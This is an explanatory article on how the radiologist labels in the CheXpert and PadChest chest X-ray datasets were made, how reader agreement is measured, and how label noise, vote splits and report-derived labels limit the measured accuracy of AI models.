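# How reliable are chest X-ray AI benchmarks? Radiologist consensus labels in CheXpert and PadChest, and the limits they set on measured accuracy

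## What a chest X-ray test set contains and how reader agreement is measured

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is a flat picture of the lungs, heart and ribs, made by passing X-rays through the body onto a detector. Air lets most of the X-rays through and appears dark, while fluid, soft tissue and bone absorb more and appear pale. The examination is quick and cheap, and it accounts for 40% of the 3.6 billion imaging procedures performed worldwide each year, according to *Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection*.

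AI models that read chest X-rays take in an image and return a score for each of several findings. A finding is something visible on the image that a person can mark present or absent, such as fluid around the lung. To measure a model's accuracy, researchers run it on a test set, a group of images that were not used to build the model. Each image has labels that the researchers treat as correct, called the reference standard. Much of the published work uses two public collections, CheXpert from Stanford University in California and PadChest from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. The labels in both are based on radiologists' readings. Radiologists often disagree about what a chest X-ray shows, so some labels may be wrong, which makes a model's measured accuracy less reliable.

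### The findings, and the lack of independent proof

Five findings matter most in what follows:

- Atelectasis is the partial or complete collapse of a lung or part of one. The collapsed part takes up less room and looks denser than normal lung.
- Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. Readers usually call it when the heart is wider than half the chest.
- Consolidation means that fluid or other material has replaced the air in the lung's air sacs, which gives an even, pale patch.
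- Oedema is fluid that has seeped into the lung tissue itself, commonly because the heart is failing.
- Pleural effusion is excess fluid in the space between the lung and the chest wall.

The wording for atelectasis, consolidation and effusion follows Bankier and colleagues' *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (2024), a standard reference for chest radiologists. They class consolidation as a descriptor, a word that describes an appearance without specifying its cause. The air sacs could be filled with pus, blood or oedema fluid. "Opacity" is a broader term for any area that looks paler than it should.

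No laboratory test can confirm that an X-ray shows a consolidation, although a culture can identify the bacteria behind a pneumonia. A CT scan from the same day would settle many such questions, and an ultrasound of the heart would settle most cases of cardiomegaly, but most patients in a large archive of old X-rays had neither. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* that a reading of the X-ray itself is often the only workable source for a reference standard. This source is weak, they note, because images can be noisy, contrast between tissues is poor, organs overlap in a flat picture, and infections and tumours can look identical.

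Test set builders ask readers, usually radiologists, to record which findings are present in each image. The reference panel is the group of readers whose combined answers become the reference standard. Most panels combine answers by majority vote, so a finding counts as present if more than half the panel marked it. Others use adjudication, in which readers see each other's answers and discuss them.

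### Labels from reports and labels from images

Labeling X-rays from their written reports is cheaper than convening a panel. Hospitals already hold a report for nearly every X-ray, and a person or software can extract findings from the text without looking at the image again. This produces a report-derived label, whereas an image-read label comes from a reader who examined the image in order to label it.

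Labels taken from reports and labels read from images record somewhat different things. The radiologist who wrote the report knew why the patient had come in and was answering a colleague's specific question, while an image reader usually has only the image and a checklist. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of label for 650 patients from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled every image without its report and every report without its image, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements about the images. Across 12 findings, 59% of the 794 positive image labels were negative in the reports, and 40% of the 618 positive report labels were negative on the images.

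How the image and report labels disagreed depended on the finding. For atelectasis, 75% of the positives that readers saw on the image had no positive label from the report, perhaps because a small area of collapse seldom changes treatment. For consolidation, 63% of the report positives had no positive label from the image. The senior radiologist attributed many of the disagreements to missing clinical history. A doctor who knows that the patient has a fever may write "consolidation" where an image reader would write only "opacity". A report-derived label can therefore be right about the patient but still be an unfair test of a model that receives only the image.

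*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports consistent results from a smaller check. Two board-certified radiologists reviewed the public labels of 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, a similar collection from Boston. Each radiologist agreed with the labels less than 60% of the time. On about a fifth of the images, one agreed with the label and the other did not. Samples of 120 give only rough estimates, and the disagreement between the two radiologists shows that their readings are not a gold standard either.

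Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2022), in *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, describe three stages at which developers need labels. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings, and should use the test set only once, at the end. In medical papers, "validation" often means this final test, as it does in the title of Duggan and colleagues' paper. Report-derived labels are a reasonable choice for training, where quantity makes up for some of the noise. Errors in test labels directly affect the score, but a test set is small enough for people to read. CheXpert follows this split, with software-extracted labels on some 224,000 images and a separate test set of 500 that radiologists read directly.

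### Scoring a model against the labels

An invented test set has 200 images, each labeled for a single finding. The reference standard marks 40 of them positive, so the prevalence, the share of positive images, is 20%. The model's calls fall into four cells.

| | Reference standard: present | Reference standard: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: present | 30 true positives (TP) | 20 false positives (FP) | 50 |
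| Model: absent | 10 false negatives (FN) | 140 true negatives (TN) | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of positive images that the model labels positive: TP / (TP + FN) = 30/40 = 0.75. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) list several such duplicate names in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*. Specificity is the share of negative images that the model labels negative: TN / (TN + FP) = 140/160 = 0.875. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 30/50 = 0.60.

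F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 60/90 = 0.67. True negatives do not enter into it. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the model's calls and the reference standard. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means every call is wrong. Here it is 4,000 / 6,928 = 0.58.

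If we add 600 more images without the finding and the model raises false alarms at the same rate as before, one in eight, prevalence drops to 5%. Sensitivity and specificity don't change, but there are now 95 false positives against the same 30 true ones, so precision falls to 0.24, F1 to 0.36 and MCC to 0.38. Reinke and colleagues warn for this reason against comparing F1 across datasets with different prevalence. This dependence on prevalence can be useful, though, to someone who has to follow up every alarm. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) includes a screening example in which sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, while F1 and MCC are good but imperfect because they take the predictive values into account.

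All of these measures need a yes or a no, but a model produces a number between 0 and 1, so somebody has to choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every possible threshold. AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The original 200 images contain 40 × 160 = 6,400 such pairs. A model with an AUC of 0.90 puts the equivalent of 5,760 of them in the right order, counting each tie as half.

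Adding more negatives like those already in a test set leaves AUC unchanged, which is why Fytas and colleagues chose it to compare label sources that differ in prevalence. Adding obviously healthy chests, however, will raise AUC. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have an excellent AUC even if its scores are useless as probabilities.

A radiologist who answers only present or absent has a single operating point, which is one pair of values for sensitivity and false-positive rate, rather than an ROC curve. Two equally skilled radiologists can have quite different operating points if one answers "present" for anything suspicious and the other does so only when there is a clear sign.

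### Measuring agreement between readers

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of images on which two readers give the same answer. Suppose they check 100 images for one finding. Both readers mark the same 5 images positive and 90 negative. Of the remaining 5, the first reader alone marks 3 positive, and the second alone marks 2 positive. Their percent agreement is 95%.

That sounds excellent until one asks what careless readers would have achieved. The first reader marked 8 images positive and the second marked 7. Had they scattered those marks at random, they would both have said "present" on 0.08 × 0.07 = 0.6% of images and both "absent" on 0.92 × 0.93 = 85.6%. Chance alone yields about 86% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the readers covered:

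κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861) ≈ 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the finding had been common, with 48 shared positives, 47 shared negatives and the same 5 disagreements, percent agreement would still be 95% but kappa would be 0.90.

Rare findings make raw agreement look high because nearly all of it comes from images that clearly lack the finding. In the example, at least one reader saw the finding on 10 images, and the readers agreed on only 5 of those. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that a long checklist can easily make this worse. People who disagree about whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck will agree that it shows no other animal, so each irrelevant animal on the list raises agreement. Chest X-ray checklists often include a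 dozen or more findings, most of them absent from most images. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that on CheXpert's 500-image test set, five radiologists unanimously judged atelectasis absent on 200 images and present on 32.

Positive agreement directly measures how well the two readers agree on positives. It is twice the number of shared positives divided by all the positive marks the two readers made: 2 × 5 / (8 + 7) = 0.67. The matching figure for negatives is 0.97. Positive agreement equals the F1 one reader would get if the other were the reference standard, so it is useful to report beside a model's F1.

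Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two readers, as Cohen's kappa does for two. Observed agreement is the share of reader pairs that agree. Five readers make ten pairs, of which all ten agree in a 5-0 vote, six in a 4-1 vote, and four in a 3-2 vote, so even the most divided panel has 40% raw pairwise agreement. To calculate chance agreement, Fleiss' kappa pools all readers' marks into one overall rate of positives, p, and uses p² + (1 − p)², whereas Cohen's kappa uses each reader's own rate.

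Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It works with any number of readers and with missing readings, and it can treat "uncertain" as lying between "absent" and "present". Duggan and colleagues used it because different radiologists had read different images. In the two-reader example all three coefficients round to 0.64, so the choice between them hardly matters with complete yes-or-no data. Percent agreement can be much higher than these coefficients. Duggan and colleagues reported raw agreement above 70% on some findings with an alpha near 0.3.

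Correcting for chance can bring kappa close to zero even when raters agree on most cases. Two raters who checked question-and-answer pairs for *BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical benchmark in Bangla, each approved 95% of the pairs and agreed with each other on 90.4%. The agreement expected by chance was 90.5%, so kappa was −0.01. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) recounts an exchange about this problem. The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every rating as though the rater had guessed. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach when nearly all the cases are alike. On that view, the low kappa is accurate, because no one can tell from data like these whether the raters can distinguish good pairs from bad.

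Two alternatives are PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa), which fixes chance agreement at 50%, and Gwet's AC1, whose chance term shrinks as a label becomes rarer. For the two readers above, they give 0.90 and 0.94. These figures look better, but they can hide poor agreement on positive cases. Li and colleagues had six radiologists label 100 chest X-rays. For blunting of the angle between diaphragm and ribs, an early sign of effusion, the two most experienced readers reached a PABAK of 0.94 but a positive agreement of zero, meaning they did not agree on a single positive case. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and publishing prevalence and raw agreement with it. For rare findings, positive agreement should also be reported.

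Labels can also be wrong when readers agree closely. The two Cambridge radiologists had a kappa of 0.94 with each other when they labelled reports for consolidation, but the kappa between those report-derived labels and the image-read labels for the same patients was about 0.22.

### Why readers disagree

Duggan and colleagues had two panels read the same X-rays and sorted the disagreements into three causes. One is detection, when a reader misses something. A faint crack in a rib is a typical example, and a reader who missed it will generally agree it is there once a colleague points it out.

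Readers also disagree about thresholds, when both see the same thing but differ on whether it is enough to count. This happens even with cardiomegaly, which has a numerical cut-off, usually a cardiothoracic ratio (the width of the heart divided by the inner width of the chest) above 0.5. But Truszkiewicz, Poręba and Gać (2021), in *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine*, explain that the ratio is valid only for images taken from back to front. Bedside images of very ill patients are usually taken from front to back, which magnifies the heart, and these patients often cannot take the full breath that widens the chest. If the ratio on such an image is 0.52, one radiologist will mark cardiomegaly and another will allow for the projection and leave the box empty, without either being mistaken.

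The third cause is classification. Readers see the same shadow and agree that it is abnormal, but name it differently. One calls a pale area consolidation and the other oedema. The choice of label depends partly on experience. In the study by Li and colleagues, the two novices used the broad label "decreased translucency" on 31 to 51 of the 100 images and the specific label "infectious infiltrate" on two at most. The two most experienced radiologists never used the broad label and applied the specific one to between 13 and 30 images. If a checklist scores each finding separately, a disagreement over consolidation or oedema counts twice, once under each finding, although both readers were looking at the same patch of lung.

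## How the CheXpert labels were made

CheXpert began with chest X-rays taken at Stanford Hospital between October 2002 and July 2017, and the radiologists' reports on them. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team labelled 224,316 images of 65,240 patients. They labelled each study, meaning all the images from one examination, rather than each image. A study usually has one frontal view and sometimes a lateral (side) view as well. The team divided the studies into three sets, with no patient in more than one. The counts below come from *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021), which three members of the original team co-wrote.

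| Set | Patients | Studies | Images | Source of the labels | Readers per study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 64,540 | 187,641 | 223,414 | Reports, through software | None |
| Validation | 200 | 200 | 234 | Images | 3 |
| Test | 500 | 500 | 668 | Images | 8 (5 on the reference panel, 3 for comparison) |

The commonly quoted total of 224,316 images includes 902 from studies that radiologists labelled. Every image in a study shares the study's label, so a lateral image scored by itself may be labelled with a finding that shows only on the frontal view.

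All three sets use the same 14 labels. Twelve are abnormalities, including the five findings defined earlier. The other two are "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, and "no finding", for images without any abnormality. One radiologist first reviewed 1,000 reports to see what software could extract from them, and the team then chose labels that were common in reports and clinically important. Labels generally describe how something looks in the image, but pneumonia is a diagnosis, which Irvin and colleagues included for images that suggest an infection.

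### Labels that software took from reports

The software reads only the impression, the part of a report where the radiologist sums up the main findings. It first searches for phrases that refer to one of the labels, using a list that several radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention as negative, uncertain or positive by matching hand-written rules against the grammar of the sentence. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.

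The software tries one group of uncertainty rules before the negation rules and a second group after them. If the negation rules came first, one of them would match the word "exclude" in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the software would record the finding as absent.

Finally, the software combines all the mentions of a finding into one label. Any positive mention makes the label positive. If there are no positive mentions, any uncertain mention makes it uncertain. If all the mentions are negative, the label is negative, and if the radiologist never mentioned the finding, it is left blank. In an example report from Irvin and colleagues, the radiologist described a netlike pattern that could come from an unusual infection or from old scarring, and noted no focal consolidation. The software marked lung opacity positive, pneumonia uncertain and consolidation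 negative, and left atelectasis blank.

The "uncertain" label covers two situations. Sometimes the radiologist was in doubt, as in "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema". Sometimes the radiologist may have been sure, but the wording is ambiguous. For example, "heart size is stable" could describe an enlarged heart or a normal one, because it only compares the current image with an earlier one.

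Blanks are far more common than explicit negatives for some findings. Garbin and colleagues count 33,376 training images with a positive label for atelectasis, 33,739 uncertain, 154,971 blank and 1,328 negative. A model needs negative examples, so developers have to assume that a blank means the finding is absent. Irvin and colleagues do this in their table of label frequencies, which lists 69% of training studies as negative for atelectasis. The assumption is safer for pneumothorax, which radiologists explicitly ruled out on 56,341 images.

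The validation studies are a random sample from the same archive as the training studies, but the readers' labels look quite different from the software's. The software found an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the heart and the structures around it, on 4.8% of training images, while readers marked it on 46.6% of validation images.

To check the software, two radiologists labelled another 1,000 reports by hand and discussed their disagreements. The 500 test studies come from the same 1,000 patients, so each has a label from its report and one from its images. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) uses these pairs to study the differences between the two kinds of label.

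### From four answers to one label

Three board-certified radiologists read the 200 validation studies and eight read the 500 test studies, each working separately. For every label, each reader chose "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" or "absent". The team counted the first two as a yes and the last two as a no. A majority vote then set each label, using all three readers on the validation set and five of the eight on the test set.

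Suppose that on one test study, one of the five panel members answers "present" for consolidation, two answer "uncertain likely" and two answer "absent". "Uncertain likely" counts as a yes, so the study gets a positive label by three votes to two, although only one reader was sure of the finding. The published label is 1, the same as if all five had answered "present". A model that gives this image a score of 0.45, arguably a fair summary of the readers' opinions, counts as wrong at a threshold of 0.5.

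Averaging the five answers would have given a different label. If "absent" counts as 0, "uncertain unlikely" as one third, "uncertain likely" as two thirds and "present" as 1, the average is 0.47, which rounds to a negative. Averaging can also change a negative label to a positive one, as when two votes for "present" and three for "uncertain unlikely" give a negative by majority but average 0.60.

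The majority rule still has advantages. With five readers, it is equivalent to taking the median answer, so a single overconfident reader can't skew the result. It also doesn't require anyone to decide how much more weight to give "present" than "uncertain likely". However, the final label no longer shows how much doubt there was.

Close votes are common. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* reports the panel's vote splits and the share of positives within each, so one can calculate how many readers voted for the positive labels on the test set.

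| Finding | Positive studies | By 3-2 | By 4-1 | By 5-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 151 | 72 | 73 | 6 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 65 | 56 | 32 |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 55 | 67 | 142 |
| Support devices | 261 | 29 | 74 | 158 |

Nearly half of the positive labels for cardiomegaly would have flipped if one reader had changed their vote, and only six were unanimous. Even a 5-0 vote does not prove that the readers were certain, because their answers were reduced to yes or no before the votes were counted, so five answers of "uncertain likely" also produce a 5-0 vote.

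Lung opacity does better partly because, as Garbin and colleagues explain, the labels form a hierarchy in which a reader who marks atelectasis or consolidation also marks lung opacity. If two readers choose consolidation, two choose atelectasis and the fifth sees nothing, each specific label gets only two of the five votes, while lung opacity gets four and has a majority. The broader label doesn't show that the four readers disagreed about what to call the pale area.

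Irvin and colleagues describe the test labels as a "consensus" of five radiologists, and later papers repeat the word. The five voted without discussing the images, so a radiologist who spotted a faint abnormality that the others missed had no chance to point it out. Irvin and colleagues also use "consensus" for the labels on the 1,000 reports, but the two radiologists who made those labels did discuss their disagreements.

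Because the vote sets the label, it also makes any reader in the minority wrong by definition. Irvin and colleagues show one study on which their model detected oedema and two readers had answered "absent" or "uncertain unlikely", and they write that the two readers "misclassified" it. They may well be right, but the images do not independently prove it.

### What the readers did not have

The readers worked from the images without the reports, the patient's history or any earlier X-rays. They therefore could not compare a shadow with an earlier image, which is how hospital radiologists can often tell whether it is new. Irvin and colleagues list the missing history and earlier X-rays as a limitation and cite older studies in which radiologists read chest X-rays less accurately without such information.

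The model worked under the same restriction, which makes its comparison with the readers fairer. But outperforming the readers under these conditions does not show that a model would outperform radiologists in their normal work.

### The eight test readers

Five of the eight test readers formed the reference panel. Irvin and colleagues scored the other three against the panel's majority vote, just as they scored the model. This separation matters because panel members help decide the correct answer, which makes them more likely to agree with it.

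Three of the panel's five radiologists had also labelled the validation set, and Irvin and colleagues drew the other two at random. Garbin and colleagues give the same account and add that these two came from the remaining five readers.

*CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), an entry dated January 2026 in an online catalogue of the Radiological Society of North America, gives a different account, in which all five panel members were chosen at random from the eight. The original account is more credible because it is more specific and people who built the dataset repeated it two years later. The two accounts imply different overlaps between the panel and the three validation readers. If all five members had been drawn at random, the probability that the panel included all three validation readers would have been 18% (10 of the 56 possible panels), and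 the average overlap would have been just under two readers.

The overlap matters because the team chose its final model on the validation set. The researchers had tried five ways of handling uncertain labels in training:

- leave them out
- count them as negative
- count them as positive
- let an earlier version of the model fill them in
- treat "uncertain" as a third category

They trained each variant three times, kept the ten best saved versions from each run and averaged the outputs of all thirty. For each finding, they then chose the variant with the highest AUC on the 200 validation studies. For atelectasis, the best variant counted uncertain labels as positive and had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.811 for the variant that counted them as negative.

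Irvin and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who writes "possible atelectasis" usually believes it is there. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if the three validation readers marked atelectasis present more readily than most radiologists do. One hint of such a tendency is that when reports used the common phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", the panel tended to mark atelectasis present and consolidation absent. That may have been correct for most of the patients. If it instead reflected a bias of these readers, a model with the same bias would have scored well on the validation set, and the team would have been more likely to select it.

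The model would then have scored well on the test set for the same reason. Three votes out of five made a majority, so whenever the three validation readers agreed, their answer became the test label. The radiologists compared with the model had no similar advantage, because none of them had helped label the studies the team used to choose it. The overlap could therefore raise the model's score, both in absolute terms and relative to those radiologists.

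The effect on the original model is probably small, because it was trained on report-derived labels and the validation set was used only to choose among a few variants and their saved versions. Models tuned more heavily on the same 200 studies could have picked up more of the three readers' habits. The leaderboard for Stanford's public competition, on Stanford ML Group's *What is CheXpert?*, lists more than 200 entries, and their developers all had access to the validation labels.

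Two members of the panel and the three comparison readers had no part in the validation labels. With each reader's separate votes, a researcher could use the majority vote of these five as a second reference standard and check whether the model's score falls or the ranking of several models changes. Any new panel would probably change the results somewhat, so the researcher should compare this change with the change that other combinations of five readers produce. This check would leave no readers to compare with the model.

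The problem doesn't arise for models trained and tuned on other data. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests such models, developed using images from the US National Institutes of Health. It combines the frontal images from both CheXpert sets into a larger sample of 720 images from 700 patients, but some of the labels come from three readers and others from five.

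### What is public today

In 2021 the test set was still private, according to Garbin and colleagues, and Stanford used it to score competition entries. The competition has since closed, and Stanford ML Group's page now links to the test labels and images, so anyone can calculate a score without submitting a model to Stanford. But developers can also look at the test labels while still adjusting a model, and readers of the published result have to trust that they didn't.

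The eight readers' separate answers are harder to get. The researchers in one study of label noise received them without the right to share them, and the study's entry in the Radiological Society's catalogue directs others to CheXpert's authors. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* reports vote counts, so other researchers have had the answers too. Anyone planning to measure reader agreement or try a different panel should get the individual answers before designing the study, because the majority labels don't show which positives were decided by a 3-2 vote.

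The images are free for non-commercial research. Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging offers downloads from its catalogue, *AIMI Shared Datasets*, through the data platform Redivis, subject to terms of use. Companies need a separate licence for commercial use. The licence that Garbin and colleagues described in 2021 also ruled out clinical use.

Two later releases from Stanford AIMI make the labels easier to inspect. *CheXpert Plus* contains 187,711 of the radiology reports, so a researcher can look up the sentence behind a report-derived label and see whether "uncertain" came from the radiologist's doubt or from wording that was hard for the software to parse. It also has the images in DICOM, the format hospitals use, whereas the original release had JPEG copies reduced to 256 shades of grey. *CheXlocalize* adds outlines of ten findings on the validation and test images. Two radiologists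 drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of three drew another set on the test images for comparison. When a label is disputed, the outlines can help show whether two radiologists were looking at the same part of the lung.

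## How the PadChest labels were made, and what report-derived labels can test

*PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) describes 160,868 chest X-rays of about 67,600 patients, taken at the San Juan university hospital in Alicante between 2009 and 2017. Eighteen radiologists read these images during their routine work and wrote 109,931 reports in Spanish, one for each study. All the labels in the original dataset come from those reports. Nobody looked at the images again to label them, whereas CheXpert's validation and test labels come from new readings of the images.

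### Coding the reports sentence by sentence

The hospital's archive of chest reports held about 500,000 sentences, but only 145,134 different ones, and the 1,000 most common made up 46% of the total. Because so many sentences were repeated, Bustos and colleagues had physicians label single sentences instead of whole reports. Software first sorted the sentences into 20 topics, such as tubes or changes in the spine, so that a physician could give the same labels to a batch of similar sentences. The physicians labeled 22,120 different sentences, which covered 27,593 reports from 2014 to 2017.

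Bustos and colleagues report that 27% of the dataset was labeled manually, and later papers repeat the figure. But the counts in the Bustos paper come to 25% of the reports and 24% of the images (39,039 images).

A report's labels are the combined labels of its sentences. This makes the coding consistent, since a stock phrase always gets the same labels. But a mistake in coding a stock phrase affects every report that contains it, and a physician who codes a sentence by itself can't use the rest of the report to work out what the radiologist meant.

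Bustos and colleagues trained a neural network on the coded sentences and used it to label the other 82,338 reports. They tested it on 500 further hand-coded sentences from reports of 2009 to 2013. It got every label right on 86% of the sentences. Its micro-F1, which pools the counts for all 193 labels before calculating F1, was 0.94 (the abstract gives 0.93). Its macro-F1, which gives rare and common labels equal weight, was only 0.49.

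That second figure is rough. Sentences have 1.33 labels on average, so 500 sentences contain about 665 labels, or three to four for each of the 193 distinct labels, and most of the 665 are for common findings. But a larger set of 2,271 sentences gave the same macro-F1, so the network probably handles rare labels badly.

Even the 0.94 measures only how closely the network's labels matched a physician's coding of the report text. Labels that matched perfectly would still lack any finding that the radiologist missed on the image or left out of the report.

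### Normal, Exclude, Suboptimal and Unchanged

Many sentences in a report name no finding. Bustos and colleagues defined four extra labels to deal with them:

- **Normal** is for sentences that describe no abnormality, rule one out or report that one has completely cleared up. A report counts as Normal only if none of its sentences has a finding or a diagnosis. There are 37,871 such studies.
- **Exclude** is for sentences that the physicians could not interpret, or that mention neither a finding nor a diagnosis, such as advice to order another scan. A report gets this label only if it has no other (1,392 studies).
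- **Suboptimal** means that the radiologist complained about the quality of the image (1,813 studies).
- **Unchanged** means that the radiologist wrote that something had stayed the same without naming it (10,140 studies).

The Unchanged label is the most likely to make a test inaccurate. Suppose a patient has a pleural effusion on Monday, and on Tuesday the radiologist writes, "Enlarged heart. No pneumothorax. Otherwise no change." The three sentences get the labels cardiomegaly, Normal and Unchanged, and Normal is then removed because cardiomegaly is present. The effusion is still visible on Tuesday's image, but Tuesday's labels don't include it.

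Bustos and colleagues advise developers to replace Unchanged with the labels from the patient's earlier study, or to remove it if there is no earlier study. But a developer who removes the label, keeps the image and treats missing labels as negative will mark a visible effusion as absent. About 9% of all studies are labelled Unchanged, so a test builder should either trace the labels back to an earlier study or leave those images out.

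### What the radiologist did not mention, or was not sure of

PadChest records only what a radiologist reported as present. CheXpert's software distinguishes a finding the radiologist ruled out from one the radiologist never mentioned. In PadChest neither has a label, and most users treat both as negative.

Whether it is safe to treat an unmentioned finding as absent depends on the finding. Bustos and colleagues warn that radiologists do not consistently mention pacemakers, catheters, old granulomas, worn vertebrae or traces of earlier surgery. Whether they do depends on the clinical question, the department that asked it and the radiologist's workload. If 100 images show a pacemaker and the reports mention 70 of them, a model that flags exactly those 100 images will have a precision of 0.70 against labels taken from the reports, even though it made no mistakes.

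PadChest has no label for doubt either. When a radiologist listed several possible diagnoses, the physicians coded all of them as present. "Pneumonia or oedema" therefore gives two positive labels, although the radiologist may well have expected only one to be right. CheXpert's software would probably have marked both as uncertain. PadChest's labels also leave out severity, so a trace of fluid and a chest half full of it are both labelled "pleural effusion".

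### Findings and differential diagnoses

Bustos and colleagues divided their labels into 174 radiographic findings and 19 differential diagnoses. A finding is what a radiologist can assert from the image alone, such as a fracture or a pneumothorax. A differential diagnosis is one of several possible explanations for what the image shows, and choosing between them requires other information, such as symptoms or blood tests. The most common diagnoses are chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, with 14,557 studies, and pneumonia, with 5,934.

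The distinction matters for scoring because a model that receives only the image lacks the information needed to settle a diagnosis. Bustos and colleagues think it may be unrealistic to expect such a model to match doctors on diagnoses, and they advise developers to evaluate the two groups separately. They did not check the diagnoses against patients' records. They cite a study in which doctors who diagnosed pneumonia from symptoms and a chest X-ray had up to 30% false positives and 30% false negatives.

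PadChest and CheXpert separate findings from diagnoses differently. Pulmonary oedema, one of CheXpert's five main findings, is a differential diagnosis in PadChest. A developer who scores a model on these five labels in both datasets is therefore scoring four findings and one diagnosis in PadChest.

The labels also form a hierarchy, so the developer has to decide which level to count as consolidation. The consolidation label, with its one subtype, has 2,106 studies. It belongs to "alveolar pattern", which has 7,637, and that belongs to "infiltrates", which has 19,850. A Spanish radiologist who wrote "alveolar pattern" may have meant what a radiologist in California would call consolidation. If the developer counts only the consolidation label, such images become negatives. Using a broader label would avoid this but include some images that do not show consolidation.

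### How later papers describe the manual subset

Because physicians coded it by hand, the manual subset has become a popular test set. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-enhanced visual-language pre-training on chest radiology images*, used all of it to test a model called KAD. Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024), in *PadChest-GR*, drew on it for a newer dataset. Both papers describe who made the labels differently from the original PadChest paper.

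| Source | Who made the labels in the manual subset |
|---|---|
| Bustos and colleagues | "Trained physicians", who coded sentences from radiologists' reports |
| Zhang and colleagues | "Board-certified radiologists", for 39,053 images |
| Coelho de Castro and colleagues | "Radiologists", for about 25% of the samples |
| *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* | Nobody specified: labels based on reports, 27% of them "manually reviewed" |

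Zhang and colleagues count 14 more images than the original paper does, but they clearly mean the same subset. Their wording is loosely true, since radiologists did write the reports, but most readers will picture radiologists going through 39,053 images and recording what they saw. *PadChest-GR* also blurs this point, even though three of its co-authors were on the original PadChest team.

The reference standard for each image in this subset is one radiologist's report, as coded by a physician. The radiologist with 20 years' experience whom Bustos and colleagues mention reviewed the label hierarchy, not the images. With only one reader per image, there are no vote splits from which to calculate a kappa or tell clear positives from doubtful ones. A high score on this subset means that a model's output matches what one radiologist chose to write down about each image.

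### PadChest-GR: radiologists return to the images

The "GR" in PadChest-GR stands for grounded reporting, in which each statement in a report comes with its location on the image. Coelho de Castro and colleagues started with 4,000 abnormal studies from the manual subset. They left out children and any study labelled Suboptimal, Exclude or Unchanged. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, split the reports into sentences with one finding each and translated them into English. Fourteen radiologists from the same hospital, nine senior and five junior, then checked the results in two stages.

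In the first stage, two radiologists independently examined each study. They had the image, the original report, the list of extracted findings, and the patient's previous X-ray if there was one. They could accept the study or flag a problem, such as poor image quality, a finding missing from the list, or a finding that only a side view would show. A study passed this stage only if both accepted it. Three senior radiologists then reviewed the 989 studies on which the first two disagreed, and at least two of the three had to approve a study for it to be kept. In the end, 3,099 of the 4,000 studies remained.

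In the second stage, two radiologists reviewed each of the 7,037 positive findings and drew boxes around it, unless it was so diffuse that the boxes would have covered more than half the image. For the 5,242 findings with two sets of boxes, the median overlap (the area covered by both sets divided by the area covered by either) was 0.53. Radiologists who accept the same finding can therefore differ a good deal over its boundaries.

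Coelho de Castro and colleagues published one set of boxes for each finding as the official version. When only one radiologist had drawn boxes, they used those. By subtraction, this seems to have happened for roughly 970 findings. The other radiologist may have thought the finding too diffuse to mark, or may not have seen it, but the label stays positive either way. The second sets of boxes are also public, so a researcher could identify these findings and ask new readers about them.

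This review makes the positive labels considerably more trustworthy, but they are not independent readings because the radiologists could see the report. A radiologist who has just read "left basal atelectasis" will look for it there, and will probably accept a faint line that someone who hadn't seen the report would pass over. The radiologists also worked with simplified copies of the images and could not adjust the contrast, which made small pneumothoraces and fine lung patterns harder for them to judge than for the radiologist who wrote the report.

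The normal studies received less scrutiny. Coelho de Castro and colleagues added 1,456 of them after the review, drawn at random from eligible studies without a positive PadChest label, to restore the wider dataset's 32% share of normal studies. The only evidence that these images are normal appears to be the original report.

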